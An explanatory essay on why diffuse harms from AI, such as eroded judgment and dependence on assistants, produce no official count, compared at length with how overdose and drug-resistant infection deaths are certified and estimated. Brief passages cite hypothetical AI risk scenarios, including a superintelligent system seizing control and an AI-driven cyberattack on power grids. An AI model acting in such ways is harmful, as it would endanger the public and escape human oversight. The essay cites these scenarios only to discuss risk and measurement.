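# Why diffuse AI harms have no death count, and whether comparable evidence could exist

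## The argument and the terms it uses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) updates a national count of drug overdose deaths every month. CDC (2026) put the number at 67,798 for the twelve months to March 2026. No office publishes a count of people whose judgment AI has weakened, so it is hard to tell whether there are few such people or a great many whom nobody has a way to find.

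Diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people and a long time, with no single event that reveals it. Examples include overdoses, drug-resistant infections and exposure to lead or asbestos. A single overdose death, for instance, doesn't reveal an epidemic. All of these did their damage over years in which governments did little. One explanation of why governments eventually acted is that somebody had counted the harm and traced it to a cause. Whether AI also does diffuse harm, and whether anyone could count it, are newer questions.

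*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) illustrates eroded judgment with a hypothetical person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply is considerate and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the person finds it harder to consider any other reading. An example of dependence would be a student who has drafted every essay with an assistant for three years and can no longer draft one alone. A degraded institution might be a benefits office whose clerks accept the same software's recommendation on thousands of applications, so that a slight bias against one group becomes routine and no rejected applicant can see it. None of these harms occurs on a specific date. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 reported AI incidents, excludes overreliance in education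 and the effects of AI companions on relationships because such harms "do not materialize in discrete instances".

### What a count needs

Suppose a town lays smooth new stone in its market square, and people begin to complain about falls. Before the council can blame the stone, it has to decide what to count. A *case definition* is the written rule for whether a person or event is counted. The council might count anyone the town's hospital treats for an injury from a fall in the square. That excludes a stumble without injury and a sprained wrist treated at home. By that rule, there were 20 falls in the last year of the old asphalt and 50 in the first year of the new stone.

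Whether fifty falls is a lot depends on how many people walked there. The *denominator* is the number of people or uses among which the harms occurred. If there were a million crossings in each year, the rate rose from 2 falls per 100,000 crossings to 5. If the new square drew two and a half million crossings, the rate stayed at 2, and the stone is no more slippery than the asphalt was. Crossings are also the unit of *exposure* here, which means contact with the suspected cause.

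The *baseline* is the amount of harm that would have occurred without the suspected cause. The previous year's 20 falls are a fair estimate, unless the second winter had more ice. In that case, falls in a neighbouring town that kept its asphalt would give a better estimate.

*Attribution* means assigning a harm to a cause, either in one person's case or as a share of all cases. If crossings held at a million and 20 is the right baseline, then 30 of the 50 falls, or 60%, would not have happened on asphalt. Epidemiologists, who study how disease and injury are distributed in populations, call such a share the population attributable fraction. It doesn't identify which 30 falls those were. The woman who slipped in the rain in worn shoes might have slipped on asphalt too. A court hearing her claim would need to settle that, but a council could decide whether to roughen the stone without knowing.

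*Legible evidence* is evidence that an official record-keeper can count, attribute to a cause and compare across places and years. The falls become legible when hospital clerks record where each one happened, using a rule that stays the same from year to year and that other towns also use. Overdose deaths already have such a rule. CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts* includes a death if its underlying cause has one of a short list of codes from a classification that nearly every country uses.

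### The argument

With these terms in hand, the worry about AI runs as follows.

1. Governments acted on slow crises because people could count the harm and attribute it to a cause.
2. Those counts relied on particular features of the harm, such as a death that produces a certificate or a chemical that a laboratory can measure.
3. Diffuse AI harms lack these features.
4. So diffuse AI harms may grow without ever producing evidence that compels anyone to act.

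A critic can deny any one of these and accept the rest. Parts of the argument appeared earlier in writing about AI risk, where people have mostly disputed whether small harms can add up to a catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that diffuse AI harms can add up to an existential risk, which is a threat to humanity's survival, or to its potential to thrive, from which there is no recovery. Writers on the subject have usually pictured a decisive, abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions could weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and violations of rights have each weakened part of society. An AI-driven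 cyberattack on power grids across three continents then sets off economic crashes, unrest and war.

Kasirzadeh likens the process to a frog in slowly heating water, and to greenhouse gases, where minor emissions add up to a large total. But no instrument measures a society's resilience the way instruments measure carbon dioxide in the air. She considers the objection that cumulative effects may be impossible to track, and replies that recognising the complexity allows better monitoring of critical thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of instability. However, she leaves the setting of thresholds to other work and grants that the monitoring would need significant development. Whether anyone could build such a monitoring system remains open.

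Li and colleagues use the term *trajectory neglect* for a tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use. They attribute this to safety work focusing first on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see. The first is salience. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own opinion leaves no such clear evidence. The second is attribution. If a user grows isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have driven the user to the assistant, or both. The third is measurement, which requires choices about outcome, duration and baseline that a test of single answers avoids. An average can also hide harm to a subgroup, and a careless search through subgroups can turn up harm that is not there.

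The position paper argues that low visibility does not make a harm less significant. It also argues that not every change in a user is a harm, since a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. The lack of a visible problem therefore does not prove that harm is present or absent. The paper takes its mechanisms from research on social media and treats them as things to investigate in AI, without assuming that the effects carry over.

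Other commentators compare AI with chemicals. *Cognitive Pollution Revisited*, an essay on social media and AI, uses the example of leaded petrol, which lowered the IQs of a generation of children although no single tank of fuel caused a measurable injury. The law's demand for a direct and proximate cause protected those responsible. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, the long-lasting synthetic compounds in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water, and predicts that the individual people whom AI harms will be almost impossible to identify. It acknowledges that the analogy is limited, because regulators face a reasonably finite set of chemicals, while AI models multiply and a minor tweak can alter how safe one is. A further difference favours the argument, because laboratories can detect lead or PFAS in blood but have no such test for how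 much advice a person has taken from a chatbot.

### Where a critic can disagree

The history of those same chemicals gives some reason to doubt premise 1, the claim that counting brought action. According to the forever-chemicals essay, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont saw signs around 1961 that low doses of PFAS enlarged the livers of rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. This case could also support the premise, because regulators who lacked the data could hardly have acted on it. Tobacco is harder to reconcile with the premise. According to *Cognitive Pollution Revisited*, the industry kept paying for research designed to produce doubt for decades after scientists had settled the question. The forever-chemicals essay warns against expecting better measurement to end policy disputes, and cites the risk communication expert Peter Sandman's formula that risk equals hazard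 plus outrage. If outrage drove much of the action in past crises, the lack of a death count for AI matters less than it seems to.

Another critic might accept that counts mattered but deny premise 2, that they depended on features of the harm itself, and suggest that they depended on the record-keepers instead. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) offers some support for this by comparing two sets of rules. European financial firms must group computer failures that share a root cause, so that small failures count together, whereas California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is framed around "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. On this view, some of the illegibility of AI harm comes from how laws are drafted, and legislators could change it.

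Existing records give considerable support to premise 3, that diffuse AI harms lack the features a count needs. The nearest thing to an official case definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. As *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports it, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The terms "series of events" and "communities" could include diffuse harms. But the public incident databases draw on news stories, and Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that these over-represent acute and dramatic events and under-represent chronic ones. News outlets would not report, for example,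 that a student cannot draft an essay. Companies also have little reason to record such harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, finds that securities filings cover almost no harms to social systems, and suggests that a harm tends to enter the filings when somebody can make the company pay for it.

Denominators are even scarcer. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) names self-driving cars as the one field where the problem largely disappears, because regulators can observe both crashes and miles driven. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes. Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate would not show that AI caused the harm; in medicine, that would require a comparison with care given without AI. *The Epidemiology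 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that epidemiology has no framework for measuring exposure to AI. Exposure can be personal, as when someone opens a chatbot, or ambient, as when an algorithm selects a person's news or helps an institution decide their case, whether or not they chose to use AI.

These points concern existing records, and premise 3 is weaker as a claim about what anyone could ever record. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting every inquiry with the same form of question: among these people or conversations, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in this period? Answering it requires a case definition and a denominator. If expert estimates span more than two orders of magnitude, their method is to give no estimate and report that the evidence cannot support even a rough figure. For a harm such as eroded judgment, the main difficulty is defining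 what counts as an event.

Someone can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because it assumes that only countable evidence moves people to act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that assumption. The paper criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario, along with accounts of gradual disempowerment (people losing influence over their institutions bit by bit as AI takes over the work), for depicting societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In these scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse. Real societies interpret a new technology, argue about it and organise against it, and they can do so without a statistic. But interpretation is an unreliable substitute for a count. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail,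 even if its accounts were sound. Presumably, people can also overlook a real danger.

### Warnings and catastrophic risk

This matters for catastrophic risk because some hopes for avoiding an AI disaster rest on a *warning shot*, a limited accident that frightens governments into cooperating before a larger one. A warning shot works only if people recognise it as a warning. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* points out that Americans already knew about the Soviet atom bomb and missile tests, but it took the Sputnik satellite in 1957 to make those facts feel significant. The same post describes how a routine blood test changed the author's eating habits when knowing that the food was unhealthy had not. So a number can prompt action as an event can, if somebody takes the measurement. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, there may be no event like Sputnik, and the first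 unmistakable event could be the collapse itself. Even a recognised warning may not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between AI developers in which the harm from a disaster falls equally on leader and follower, so it cancels out of the comparison between them. A warning shot therefore changes little by itself, unless the shock is severe enough to bring in liability rules or other measures that change what the racers stand to gain.

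## How an overdose death becomes a statistic

Premise 2 is that past counts relied on particular features of the harm. Overdose deaths are a good case for identifying those features because researchers have documented how officials count these deaths and many of the ways the count goes wrong.

### From the body to the certificate

Suppose a 41-year-old roofer in Tennessee dies in his flat on 9 March 2026. His brother finds him the next morning, with white powder on the table. Tennessee law requires someone to notify the county medical examiner of any violent, unnatural or suspicious death, and the Tennessee Medical Association lists overdoses of legal and illegal drugs as examples of such deaths. The medical examiner must then investigate and certify the death. In other states a coroner may do this instead, often an elected official who need not be a doctor.

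The medical examiner has the room searched, talks to the brother and sends blood and urine to a laboratory. Until the results come back, the death certificate reads "pending investigation". Some weeks later the laboratory reports fentanyl and cocaine.

Toxicology could identify fentanyl only because someone had requested the test. Slavova, Delcher and colleagues (2019) point out in *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* that the United States has no nationally accepted standard for toxicology after death. In a 2017 survey, only between half and three-quarters of medical examiners and coroners always requested tests for fentanyl and heroin. Heroin is hard to identify even when they request the test, because the body quickly converts it to morphine, which is also a medicine. The San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *Preliminary Accidental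 Drug Overdose Data Report* (2025) therefore uses the term "heroin-likely", a judgement based on short-lived chemical markers, the ratio of morphine to codeine, or details of the case.

The medical examiner then writes the cause of death. Professional guidance is to name every drug that contributed and leave out any that was merely present. When the blood contains several drugs, it is usually impossible to tell which ones contributed, so certifiers customarily list every drug above a trace. For the roofer, the medical examiner writes "acute fentanyl and cocaine toxicity" and ticks "accident". Nobody has established that the fentanyl would have killed him without the cocaine. Certifiers also treat some drugs differently. Slavova and colleagues cite a Kentucky study in which certifiers listed fentanyl as a contributing drug 89% of the time and the sedative diazepam less than 40% of the time.

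### From the certificate to the monthly figure

The certificate goes to the state's office of vital statistics, which sends its wording to CDC's National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). NCHS translates the wording into codes from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Each death gets a single code for its underlying cause, and it counts as an overdose death if that code falls in one of four groups. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (Garnett and Miniño, 2026) gives the share of deaths in each group.

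| Underlying-cause code | Meaning | Share of overdose deaths, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| X40–X44 | Unintentional | 91.6% |
| X60–X64 | Suicide | 5.6% |
| X85 | Homicide | Under 1% |
| Y10–Y14 | Undetermined intent | 2.7% |

Because the total includes all four groups, disagreements about intent don't change it. In 2016, certifiers left the intent undetermined in 68% of Maryland's drug deaths and 1% of Connecticut's, but the total counts a death whether or not its intent was determined. The definition excludes some deaths that drugs may well have caused, such as one from a heart infection after years of injecting heroin.

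NCHS adds up to 20 further codes for contributing causes, and these identify the drugs. An opioid death is an overdose death with at least one of six codes:

- T40.0, opium
- T40.1, heroin
- T40.2, natural and semisynthetic opioids such as morphine and oxycodone
- T40.3, methadone
- T40.4, other synthetic opioids, including fentanyl
- T40.6, opioids that the certifier did not specify further

The roofer's record gets an underlying-cause code in the range X40–X44, plus T40.4 for the fentanyl and T40.5 for the cocaine. His death counts once in the national total, once under synthetic opioids and once under cocaine, which is why the figures for separate drugs add up to more than the total. If the medical examiner had written only "drug overdose", NCHS would still have counted him in the total. But his only drug code would typically have been T50.9, "other and unspecified drugs", so he would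 have been missing from the opioid figures.

Each month, NCHS takes the records it has received by a cutoff date, generally the first Sunday, and publishes totals for twelve-month periods, with a lag of about four months. The roofer's death would be among the 67,798 that CDC published for the year ending March 2026, 12.3% fewer than the year before.

That figure is a *predicted* count. The *reported* count is the number of overdose deaths in the records so far, and it is too low because some certificates are still pending. To correct for this, NCHS compares earlier provisional counts with the final totals that followed. CDC explains that if provisional counts had typically reached 90% of the final number, staff would multiply the new count by about 1.1. If the roofer's toxicology results were still outstanding in August, he would be missing from the reported count, and the predicted count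 would account for him only through this average adjustment.

The correction is usually small. For 2025, it raised the count from 68,632 reported deaths to 69,973, or by 2%, according to *US drug overdose deaths drop for 3rd consecutive year* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). However, it depends on the near future resembling the recent past. In June 2025, several news outlets reported that deaths had surged that January. *Reported 2025 drug overdose 'spike' was an illusion, new study finds* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes how Lori Ann Post and her co-authors traced the surge to the prediction model. CDC scientists had used data from 2022 and 2023, when deaths were high, to adjust figures for a period of rapid decline, and later revisions removed the spike.

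### The latest figures

CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives provisional estimates of 69,973 deaths in 2025 and 81,313 in 2024. Estimated deaths involving opioids fell from 55,296 to 44,564. Garnett and Miniño report a final 2024 count of 79,384, nearly 2,000 lower than the provisional estimate. One reason for the difference is that final counts leave out people who lived abroad, who account for some 400 to 500 deaths. Another is that NCHS closes the annual file in the summer, while its internal database continues to receive corrections. Comparing the 2025 estimate with the final 2024 count would therefore show a fall of 12%, instead of the 14% fall between the two provisional estimates.

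Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, note that the decline continued into 2026 but slowed, and that several western states had seen increases from late 2024. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, compared the year to March 2025 with the year to March 2026 and found that deaths fell in 842 counties and rose in 430. Jennings could not tell how deaths had changed in nearly half of all counties, because CDC withholds exact counts between one and nine.

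The count also does not show why deaths rise or fall. CDC mentions wider access to naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), more addiction treatment and changes in the drug supply as possible reasons for the decline, but Jennings notes that CDC has not quantified how much each contributed. A laboratory test is needed to attribute a death to fentanyl, but attributing a fall in deaths to naloxone requires an estimate of how many people would have died without the wider access, which no laboratory can measure.

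### How much the count misses

Late death certificates are one source of error. CDC compared its provisional figures for the last quarter of 2015 with the final ones. In states where fewer than 1% of all death records were pending, the provisional overdose count was about 5% too low. Where more than 1% were pending, it could be as much as 30% too low. A small backlog can have this large an effect because overdoses take longer to investigate than most deaths, so they make up a large share of the pending records.

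That error shrinks as the paperwork arrives, but a certificate that never names a drug leaves a permanent gap. Buchanich, Balmert and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Incomplete Death Certificates on Estimates of Unintentional Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths*, tried to estimate how many opioid deaths were missed this way. They sorted the 438,607 accidental overdose deaths in the United States from 1999 to 2015 into those involving an opioid, those involving only other drugs, and those with no drug specified. They then assumed that, within each state and year, opioids were as common among the unspecified deaths as among those with a known drug. For example, if a state had 600 opioid deaths, 200 deaths from other drugs and 200 unspecified, opioids would account for three-quarters of the deaths with a known drug. The method would therefore count 150 of the unspecified deaths as opioid deaths,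 raising the opioid total to 750.

This reallocated more than 70,000 deaths nationwide. In Alabama, Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, more than 35% of accidental overdose deaths had no drug specified. State totals for reallocated deaths ranged from nine in Vermont to 11,152 in Pennsylvania, according to ACDIS's *Opioid deaths 70,000 higher than previous estimates between 1999-2015*. Much of the variation probably comes from who fills in the form. States with county coroners tended to have more unspecified deaths, and Buchanich said in a release from UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, that coroners often lack the medical training to determine a cause of death from a toxicology report.

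The estimate of 70,000 assumes that overdose deaths with no drug specified resemble the others, which Slavova and colleagues call reasonable but hard to verify. The assumption would be wrong if certifiers left the drug out more often when the case was confusing, or when a family objected to the word "heroin". A later analysis by Boslett, Denham and Hill, summarised in Partnership to End Addiction's *Number of Opioid Deaths May be Much Higher Than Previously Believed*, estimated that 99,160 opioid deaths were missing from the official count for 1999 to 2016. Including them would raise that count by about 28%. The later analysis covered an extra year and a larger set of deaths, so the two estimates are not directly comparable, but both imply a large undercount.

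Death certificates can also be wrong about who died. Garnett and Miniño warn that certificates often record the wrong race for American Indian and Alaska Native people, which makes death rates for that group about 34% too low. Even so, the group had the highest overdose death rate of any in 2024.

### Why the trend survives the errors

If officials miss a fifth of opioid deaths every year, each year's total is too low, but a doubling of deaths still appears as a doubling. A false trend can appear if the share they miss changes from year to year.

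In South Carolina, for example, the recorded death rate from prescription opioids rose from 4.7 per 100,000 people in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. But in January 2014 the state's vital statistics office began a process to collect drug names for all deaths, and the share of drug-poisoning death certificates that named a drug rose from 57.7% to 94.4%. Scaling both years up as if every certificate had named a drug gives rates of roughly 8.1 and 9.9. This rough correction suggests that the death rate rose by about a fifth, and that most of the apparent doubling came from more complete death certificates.

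A sudden jump like this is fairly easy to catch, but Slavova and colleagues warn that gradual improvement in reporting is harder to spot. Nationally, the share of overdose death certificates that identify a drug rose gradually from 81% in 2014 to 96% in 2024, so some of the increase in recorded opioid deaths must come from more complete certificates.

Better recording of which drugs were involved cannot explain most of the increase. In Buchanich and colleagues' data, accidental opioid deaths rose from 5,868 in 1999 to 29,383 in 2015. There were 11,128 accidental overdose deaths of every kind in 1999, including those with no drug specified. Even if all of them had involved an opioid, the 2015 figure would still be more than two and a half times as high.

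The total for all drugs is even more reliable, because it includes overdose deaths for which the certifier named no drug. *U.S. Drug Overdose Deaths Increased by 31 Percent in 2020*, from Trust for America's Health, gives 16,849 deaths for 1999, and the annual total peaked at 107,941 in 2022. Better recording alone could explain that rise only if medical examiners and coroners had missed about 91,000 overdoses in 1999. Recording errors do matter for smaller questions, such as whether deaths rose last January or whether Pennsylvania has a worse opioid problem than Vermont. For comparisons between states, epidemiologists recommend the total for all drugs.

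### Five features the count depends on

The roofer's death became a statistic because of five features of the harm and of the system that recorded it:

1. a dated and unmistakable endpoint;
2. a substance detectable in the body;
3. a legal duty to record the death;
4. a recorder independent of the seller;
5. a stable code.

Without a death, there is hardly a count at all. Addiction doesn't begin on a particular day, and two doctors may disagree about whether a patient has it. Even nonfatal overdoses are much harder to count than fatal ones. The CDC's *Overdose Prevention Data Channel* tracks them through suspected cases in emergency departments, and some states do not share all of their data. If the brother had arrived a few hours earlier and revived the roofer with naloxone, and neither had gone to hospital, no official total would include the overdose.

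If fentanyl left no trace in the blood, the medical examiner would have only the powder and the brother's account as evidence. That might be enough to certify an overdose but not to identify the drug. Without the powder, the death could be mistaken for a heart attack. *The Burden of Opioid-Related Mortality in the United States* cites missing toxicology results as a reason its totals are probably too low. Losing the blood evidence would therefore mainly make it harder to link deaths to a particular drug, but it would also make the total less accurate.

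The law requires someone to certify each death, so states receive a certificate for practically everyone who dies. But naming the drug has been more a matter of local habit. State of Oregon's *Certifying External Causes of Death*, for instance, tells certifiers to specify the drug or, failing that, to write "unknown drugs". Around the mid-2010s, about a fifth of US overdose certificates identified no specific drug. If reporting the death were also optional, a rising total could mean that more people were dying or that more coroners were reporting deaths, and nobody could easily tell which.

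The case for an independent recorder rests more on reasoning than on evidence from overdoses, since no country has left this count to the sellers. A street dealer keeps no tally of dead customers. A lawful manufacturer might keep one but would have reason to hide it, as DuPont hid its findings on PFAS. A medical examiner earns nothing from fentanyl sales. A recorder independent of the sellers can still depend on government, however. After the false spike of 2025, some people suspected officials of manipulating the figures, a charge Post rejects. Filter's *Delayed CDC Data Show the Drop in Overdose Deaths Has Slowed Down* (2026) reports that a federal shutdown interrupted the monthly releases from September 2025 until mid-January. The state certificates behind the delayed figures still existed.

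Without a common code, an analyst would have to decide whether one county's "fentanyl toxicity" belongs with another's "narcotic overdose", and repeat that decision for every county and year. NCHS and the US Food and Drug Administration have built software that searches the text of death certificates for drug names, but it cannot find a name that the certifier left out. Even with a common code, the kinds of deaths it covers can change. CDC used to count deaths with codes T40.2 to T40.4 as *prescription* opioid deaths. Then illegally made fentanyl, which has the same code (T40.4) as hospital fentanyl, spread through the drug supply. By 2016, T40.4 appeared in fewer than 20% of these deaths in Utah and more than 80% in Massachusetts. The "prescription opioid" deaths were therefore probably mostly from prescription painkillers in Utah but from street fentanyl in Massachusetts.

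## Resistant infections and exposure records: counting harm that no certificate names

Suppose a 68-year-old woman with leukaemia dies in hospital of a bloodstream infection. Her doctors gave her a standard antibiotic for a day and a half before the laboratory reported that the bacteria were resistant to it, and they switched to an effective drug too late. Her death has nearly everything that made the roofer's overdose countable, including a date, a laboratory result and a legal duty to certify it. But her certificate may well list leukaemia and not mention the resistance.

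### Why certificates leave resistance out

*Antimicrobial resistance and death certification* (Baltas, Rawson and colleagues, 2024) examined how often death certificates leave out resistance when it caused the death. In 2022, 758 patients died at University College London Hospitals. Two investigators independently read the records of those who had a positive laboratory sample in their last 28 days, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that resistance had caused 32 of the deaths. Twenty of the 32 certificates mentioned an infection, but none mentioned resistance.

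Doctors are more likely to record a chronic illness such as cancer than an infection as the main cause of death, according to *Understanding the impact of resistant bugs on deaths in England*, a study's entry in the ISRCTN registry. Official statistics give each death only one underlying cause, so they count a cancer patient who dies of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that began in an intravenous line as a cancer death. ICD-10 has codes for resistance, but *Global disease burden due to antibiotic resistance* (Woolhouse, Waugh and colleagues, 2016) describes them as rarely used. When Reuters investigated, most US states did not require doctors to mention MRSA, a resistant form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, on death certificates. One doctor who had left it off a certificate told Reuters that he thought "it didn't matter", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

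Some of these omissions are a matter of habit, which officials can change. According to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the Royal College of Pathologists asked British medical examiners in November 2022 to encourage doctors to record the organism and whether it was resistant on death certificates. Certificates written since then may be more informative than those in the London study.

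Even perfect certificates would leave two problems. The first is deciding which deaths to count. In 18 of the 32 London deaths, the bacteria belonged to species that are naturally resistant to the drug the patient first received. In the other 14, the bacteria had acquired resistance. Someone measuring the harm from antibiotic overuse would probably count only the 14, while someone measuring the harm from delayed treatment would count all 32.

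The second problem is causation. *Improving the estimation of the global burden of antimicrobial resistant infections* distinguishes dying because of a drug-resistant infection from dying while having one. Bloodstream infections kill many people even when the first antibiotic works, so even a certificate that recorded the woman's resistant bacteria couldn't show whether she would have survived a non-resistant infection. Answering that requires comparing her with other patients.

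### Two comparisons, two totals

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same kind of bloodstream infection. Of these, 700 have *susceptible* bacteria, which the usual drugs kill, and 20% of these patients (140) die. The other 300 have resistant bacteria, and 30% of these patients (90) die.

If the 300 patients with resistant infections had had susceptible ones instead, 20% of them, or 60, would still have died. On this comparison, resistance caused 30 of the 90 deaths. If the patients had had no infection at all, none of the 90 would have died of one. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project uses both comparisons, and calls the 30 deaths *attributable* to resistance and the 90 *associated* with it.

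*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024) gives GRAM's latest global figures. It estimates that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were associated with bacterial resistance (95% uncertainty interval 4.23 to 5.19 million), including 1.14 million that were attributable to it (1.00 to 1.28 million). Readers easily mistake the two totals for separate groups of people. An AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) describes the 4.7 million as "others", which would bring the toll to nearly six million.

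The totals differ about fourfold because most people who die with a resistant infection are already very ill, and a susceptible infection would have killed many of them too. In the example, a third of the deaths in the resistant group were attributable to resistance, and worldwide the share is about 24%.

The right total to use depends on what a government plans to do. De Kraker and Lipsitch (2021), in *Burden of Antimicrobial Resistance*, point out that a new antibiotic in effect turns a resistant infection into a susceptible one, so the attributable figure is the right measure of its benefits. A vaccine prevents the infection altogether, so the associated figure fits better. For other interventions, the choice depends on how strains compete, because susceptible strains may replace resistant ones as those become rarer, and patients would still fall ill. However, when MRSA declined in two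 Boston hospitals, infections with susceptible *S. aureus* stayed level, which suggests that the patients who avoided MRSA mostly avoided infection.

De Kraker and Lipsitch recommend reporting both totals as bounds on what controlling resistance could achieve, but each bound seems imperfect. The attributable figure assumes that the patient would have been infected either way, so it misses some of the harm when resistance leads to the infection itself. For example, surgeons give antibiotics before bowel operations to prevent infection, and a resistant strain can cause an infection where a susceptible one would not. The associated figure may overstate the deaths that controlling resistance could prevent. Laxminarayan and colleagues, quoted in HIFA's *Lancet* (2026), argue that a substantial portion of associated deaths are of patients who never received the correct antibiotic, because of misdiagnosis,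 shortage or cost, or who had no access to proper care for sepsis.

Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, used a model to estimate that if the world used 10% fewer antibiotics and nothing else changed, there would be 38,000 fewer attributable deaths a year, about 3% of GRAM's attributable total. All of these figures describe the same bacteria, but they differ because each is calculated against a different alternative.

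### The attributable fraction

The population attributable fraction, which was 60% for the falls in the market square, has a standard formula:

**PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))**

Here *p* is the share of the population that is exposed, and *RR* is the *relative risk*, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. In the hospital example, 30% of patients had a resistant infection, so *p* = 0.3. Their risk of death was 30%, compared with 20% for the other patients, so *RR* = 1.5. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the denominator is 1.15, and the result is about 13%.

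The formula sets the deaths that would have occurred without exposure at 1. The exposed 30% of patients have a 50% higher risk, which adds 0.15. Total deaths are 1.15, of which 0.15, or 13%, are due to the exposure. Counting patients gives the same answer, since 30 of the 230 deaths is also 13%.

For one exposed person who has died, the probability that the exposure caused the death is (RR − 1)/RR, which here is 0.5/1.5, or one third. This is higher than 13% because it leaves out the 140 patients who died without a resistant infection. Of the 90 who died with one, 30 would otherwise have lived.

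As with the falls, nobody can say which 30, because the two kinds of death look the same at the bedside and under the microscope. A doctor could truthfully tell each of the 90 families that their relative would probably have died anyway, even though 30 of the patients would not have. The investigators in London tried to identify individual victims by judging from each patient's notes whether resistance had delayed effective treatment and led to death. That method produces a list of names, but it requires expert reviewers, detailed records and a rule for resolving disagreements. GRAM's method produces a worldwide total without identifying individual victims.

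### From hospital records to a global total

GRAM multiplies five estimates together for each country, year and age group:

1. the number of deaths involving sepsis;
2. the share of these due to each type of infection, such as pneumonia;
3. the share of those due to each bacterium;
4. the share of that bacterium's infections that resist a given drug;
5. the extra risk of death when they do.

Suppose a country has 10,000 deaths involving sepsis. If 40% of these are from pneumonia, and the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* causes 20% of the pneumonia deaths, then *Klebsiella* pneumonia killed 800 people. With the same p and RR as before, about 104 of these deaths would be attributable to resistance and about 313 associated with it. GRAM repeats this calculation for 84 combinations of bacterium and drug in 204 countries and territories.

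The project drew on 520 million records, including laboratory samples, hospital discharges, death certificates, insurance claims and drug sales, but they are very unevenly spread. GRAM built its models for the first two steps from detailed records in only 23 countries, then applied those models to less detailed data on causes of death from 195. Seven countries and territories had no data for any step. Where records are thin, the model relies on regional patterns and related facts such as how many antibiotics a country consumes. Records from before 2000 are especially thin because Europe and the United States began systematic monitoring only in the late 1990s, so the estimate for 1990 depends heavily on the model.

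The relative risks are another weak point. GRAM had too little data to estimate them separately for each country, so it assumed that a resistant infection raises the risk of death by the same proportion everywhere. A large study of Asian hospitals now gives reason to doubt this. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) reports that Yin Mo and colleagues followed 9,496 patients in 41 hospitals who had either a bloodstream infection caught in hospital or pneumonia caught on a ventilator. Within 28 days, 37.7% of patients with resistant infections had died, compared with 30.0% of those with susceptible ones. Resistance raised the risk most in lower-middle-income countries and made little or no difference in hospitals in high-income countries.

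Resistant strains caused 73.7% of the infections in the study. Using the raw death rates, the formula attributes about 16% of deaths to resistance. After adjusting for age, underlying illness, severity and other differences between patients, the researchers attributed 19.8% of deaths to resistance, compared with 10.5% in earlier modelling. This is good evidence that the models understate the toll of severe hospital infections in poorer countries. It doesn't show that the global total should be twice as high, because the study covered only two kinds of infection, and only patients in hospitals that could test for them.

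Better records can also make the uncertainty look larger. *The Burden of Antimicrobial Resistant Bacteremia in Ontario* compared patients across a Canadian province and attributed 869 deaths over five years to resistant bloodstream infections, with a 95% interval from 100 to 2,555. GRAM's global estimate has a proportionally much narrower interval, even though it includes countries with much worse records. Pooling data from many places reduces the role of chance, but GRAM's interval doesn't account for possible error in the shared relative risk.

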